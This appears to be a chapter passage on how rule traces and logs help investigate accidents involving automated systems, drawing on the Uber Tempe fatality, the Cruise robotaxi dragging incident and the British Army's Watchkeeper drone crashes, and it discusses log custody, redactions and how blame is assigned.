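On 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the following classifications of the woman from the car's log.

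| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
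| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed the object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. One position gives no speed or direction, so the software usually treated the woman as stationary. If the class stayed the same for long enough, the software predicted that she would move along the lane with the traffic, because it generally assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles. None of the predictions in the log predicted that she would walk across the road.

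By a rough calculation, if the discarded positions had led to a correct prediction 2.6 s before impact, the car would have had just enough room to stop. It covered about 50 m in that time, and from 44.6 mph it could have stopped in about 42 m within the software's own braking limits (7 m/s², with braking force building up at no more than 5 m/s³). When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 s before impact, about 22 m remained.

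From the NTSB's description of the design, an investigator could write down at least four rules that applied:

- If an object's class changes, ignore its earlier positions.
- If an object's class is "other", assume that it stays where it is.
- If preventing a collision would take harder braking than the limits allow, hold back braking for one second.
- If braking within the limits still can't prevent the collision after that second, sound an alert and slow down gradually.

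Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software didn't alert the employee when the delay began. The alert came 0.2 s before impact, and she took the steering wheel 0.18 s later.

The missing rule concerned people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software assigned them no goal, although it could sometimes predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, since the design didn't consider jaywalkers. That may be right, but the published timeline lists only the labels and doesn't show how her location affected them. The cause matters for the repair because a new rule about where pedestrians walk would not have applied to someone labelled as a bicycle.

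The investigators also had evidence from outside Uber's system. Volvo's control modules had separately stored 8 to 15 s of data, which agreed with Uber's log on the car's movements. This was a good check on speed and timing, but it couldn't confirm the labels, which existed only in Uber's log. The outside evidence also needed interpretation. A Volvo safety module detected that the car might be running off the road and tightened the driver's seat belt 1.7 s after impact. The investigators concluded from the timing that the car had made contact with the woman a second time. They also visited the site at the same hour on later nights and found that the dashcam video made the road look darker than it was.

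The employee told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log recorded no interaction in the last 19 minutes. An inward-facing camera showed that for most of the last 6 s she was looking down towards where she had put her phone.

Uber and Volvo each replayed the crash. Volvo simulated its factory-fitted emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. It used 20 variations of the woman's path and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through newer software from September 2018. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 s before the time of impact and would have begun to brake more than 4 s before it.

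Uber's result doesn't show which repair helped, because the new software kept earlier positions, had no one-second delay and included other changes. A better test would restore one old feature at a time. Recorded images can also be replayed only so far, because once the simulated car brakes, it is no longer where the real car was when the cameras recorded the next image.

### A front impact recorded as a side impact

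On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it moved off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). Cruise (2024) published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultants Exponent.

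After a collision, the taxi's software chose a response based partly on where the impact occurred. Just before this collision, the lidar sensors it relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the taxi, so it classified the impact as a side collision and chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but a map error made the software treat its position as an unacceptable place to stop.

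If a rule-based system had made the same decision, its trace might look like this, with Exponent's findings on the right.

```
pull over to the outermost lane
├─ the impact was on the side                False: it was at the front
│  └─ the object was beside the taxi         False: she was in front of it
└─ the taxi is not in an acceptable place    False: it was in the right lane
   └─ map label for the edge of the lane     Wrong
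```

Exponent describes the wrong impact location as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor, but the tree doesn't rank them. Correcting the location would have led to an emergency stop, and correcting the map might also have kept the taxi where it was.

The software's classification of the woman as a pedestrian became intermittent after the Nissan hit her, and the last correct label came 0.3 s before the taxi hit her. Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the dragging. The software responded to a collision with any object other than a vehicle as if the object were a pedestrian, so a steady label would have led to the same manoeuvre. Someone reading the raw log could easily blame the intermittent label, which resembles the error in Tempe.

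While the taxi was dragging the woman, its left-hand camera had her feet and lower legs in view. The software detected her legs briefly but didn't classify or track them. This would probably have added no fact to a knowledge base, and the trace would contain nothing for an investigator to question. The four categories for impact location (front, rear, left side and right side) also don't fit a person trapped underneath.

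The taxi finally stopped because its left rear wheel had been turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction that required an immediate stop. Stopping was the right action, but the software still had no record of a person under the taxi.

Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed to the accident, and Uber's system hadn't reported any failures in Tempe either, so searching either log for error messages would not have helped. Both programs ran as their developers had written them, but they used wrong information about where a person was or what she was doing.

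### When an aircraft's software decides that it has landed

Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance drone. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) explains that an onboard computer has full control of the flying surfaces and the crew can only send it commands. The computer's logic includes "state machines", programs that are always in one of a fixed set of states and move to another when certain conditions hold. State machines closely resemble if-then rules, and an investigator can follow them in much the same way.

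The aircraft WK006 crashed at Boscombe Down in southern England on 2 November 2015. The investigators used its logs, which included the onboard logic's decisions. According to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016), the computer registered on final approach that the aircraft had touched the ground and bounced. Normally, the computer would then have switched from the "approach" state to "air jump". If it detected no more ground contact for a few seconds after that, it would have abandoned the landing and tried again. But the crew had switched on "master override", which kept the computer in the "approach" state. The aircraft's vertical acceleration then fell far enough to meet the next condition in the landing logic.

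FlightGlobal describes a Watchkeeper crash in which the crew feared that the laser altimeter would misread a wet runway and make the aircraft abort its landing. To prevent this, they selected master override, which disabled every automatic abort. In turbulent air, the computer then wrongly registered a touch on the ground. The rule that should have fired existed, but the override had disabled it. A trace of the rules that fired would omit this unless it also included the overrides in force. The investigation should also cover the crew's reasons for using the override.

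An earlier aircraft, WK031, had crashed in October 2014 at West Wales Airport. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* reports that its system wrongly detected a landing on final approach and pitched the aircraft into the ground. A third, WK050, had the opposite problem at the same airport. Forces News reports that it landed beyond its touchdown point, but the computer did not detect the landing and made the aircraft take off again near the end of the runway. The pilot cut the engine at 12 m, and the aircraft glided into a tree.

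The three accidents are more informative together than separately. An engineer who knew only about the first two might make the test for "landed" stricter, which could cause more accidents like the third. Investigators who record their findings in a shared vocabulary can search for every case in which "landed" was wrongly true or wrongly false. The WK006 inquiry had to do a similar search by hand, because its terms of reference required it to look for similarities with WK031. The public had to wait longer for the comparison, because the government did not publish *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) until nine months after WK006 crashed.

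Flight logic can also lack a check that would seem obvious to a pilot. CHIRP, a UK safety-reporting charity, relays the case of a remotely piloted aircraft whose pilot had overridden its planned altitude without realising how this would affect the approach. The aircraft began to land about 4,000 feet too high, overshot the runway and crashed in a field. A list of the rules that fired would include the one that began the landing, but the investigator still has to ask why nothing compared the aircraft's height with the height it needed.

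A more recent accident shows the value of recording what the machine did as well as what its software told it to do. In August 2025, the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reported on a Tekever AR3 drone that suddenly pitched down and hit the ground during a training flight. The recorder had stored the commands to the servos, the small motors that move the control surfaces, but not the positions they reached. Even a perfect trace of the software's reasoning would not have shown whether the servos moved as commanded. The manufacturer concluded that a servo had probably failed and said it would modify the system to record feedback from all the flight control servos.

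### Who holds the logs

In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB relied on Uber for a summary of the relevant data and a playback of the sensor readings. Uber's chief of staff for the project and a Volvo director also sat with an NTSB investigator on the group that examined the automation. Investigators can hardly avoid relying on the companies involved, because few outsiders can interpret such a log unaided. But this risks letting a company with an interest in the outcome choose what to summarise. The data from Volvo's control modules was valuable partly because Uber's software hadn't produced it, although Volvo had an interest in the result of its own simulation.

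In San Francisco, the police let Cruise take the taxi from the scene in return for a 14-second video, which did not show the dragging. A 45-second video showing the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify staff until 6:28 a.m., after it had uploaded all the taxi's data. Meanwhile, Cruise had been briefing the media. In draft talking points from 12:16 a.m., it claimed that the taxi came to a complete stop right after the impact.

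Some people knew more than the company's leaders did. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the taxi had moved. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) notes that the remote assistance team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately, while the crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer who had looked at the remote assistance data posted about it in the company's incident channel.

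Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with government officials. Cruise tried to play the full video at those meetings, but poor internet connections interfered with playback at several, and nobody pointed out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. The lawyers found no proof that staff had intended to mislead regulators. Cruise had a much worse record of its disclosures than of the taxi's movements, and the lawyers couldn't establish conclusively which video the department had seen.

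The lawyers weren't independent either. Smith (2024) points out that their clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't mention GM's. Exponent also worked for Cruise, and warned that it couldn't guarantee the accuracy or completeness of the material it received.

Investigators can have a machine's log and still not understand it. Janes quotes an army general's finding that the UK Ministry of Defence and the contractor Thales had "an incomplete level of detailed technical understanding" of Watchkeeper, which derives from a drone made by the Israeli company Elbit Systems. If an operator buys a machine without access to its rules and their documentation, its investigators may see that the state changed to "landed" but be unable to find out why.

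### Trade secrets

Cruise published Exponent's analysis with redactions to protect confidential business information. The redactions cover the software version, some of the inputs to the collision detection system, and most of the detailed section on how the taxi responded after the impact. Readers can follow Exponent's conclusions but can't check them against the software's logic. The NTSB published the version number of Uber's software and explained the conditions for emergency braking, including the numerical limits.

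Companies have a real interest in keeping some details private, and a rule trace could make a compromise easier. A company could give investigators the complete rule file in confidence and publish only the rules and facts involved in the accident. R1, for example, is a single sentence and reveals little about how the camera's detector works. The company could also deposit a hash of the file with an independent body before the first flight, so that investigators could check that the file had not been changed since.

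The investigator should choose which rules to publish. If the drone company published only R0 to R4 after the accident at pad B, readers would see that each had worked as written. Only someone with access to the whole file could confirm that no rule required a fresh look at the pad.

### Why a trace does not settle blame

Any one of three changes could have prevented the death in Tempe. The NTSB found that an attentive employee would probably have had time to avoid the woman or lessen the impact. Volvo's braking system avoided her in most of the simulations, and the software might have stopped in time if it had kept her earlier positions. Because each change might have been enough on its own, neither Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility nor a trace can rank the three.

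Moving from causes to blame requires deciding what each person or company should have done. None of the factors the NTSB identified appears in the log of object classes. The agency gave the probable cause as the employee's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of such employees and failure to guard against their inattention, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

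The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and US law bars the agency's accident reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Courts and prosecutors ask different questions and have to reach their own conclusions. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, and the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

In the Cruise accident, responsibility for the first impact has little bearing on responsibility for the dragging, which was a separate harm. The police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault for the collision, and also cited the pedestrian for a traffic violation. Exponent concluded that a human driver in the taxi's position probably couldn't have avoided hitting her either, but that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

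People can also agree on every line of a trace and still disagree about what it means. The WK031 inquiry found that the landing computer had worked "as designed but not as intended". Air Marshal Dick Garwood, head of the Defence Safety Authority, agreed, but in a comment quoted in IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*, he preferred to call the logic "not fit for purpose". His wording directs attention to the people who designed, bought and approved the system.

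For the delivery drone, a record of who owned each rule would give an investigator a starting point. If R4 had an entry like the one for R1, it would name the person who could have required a recent observation of the pad. The investigator would still need interviews and emails to learn whether that person knew about the gap, or had asked for a repair and been refused. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people to find out what Cruise's staff had known and when.
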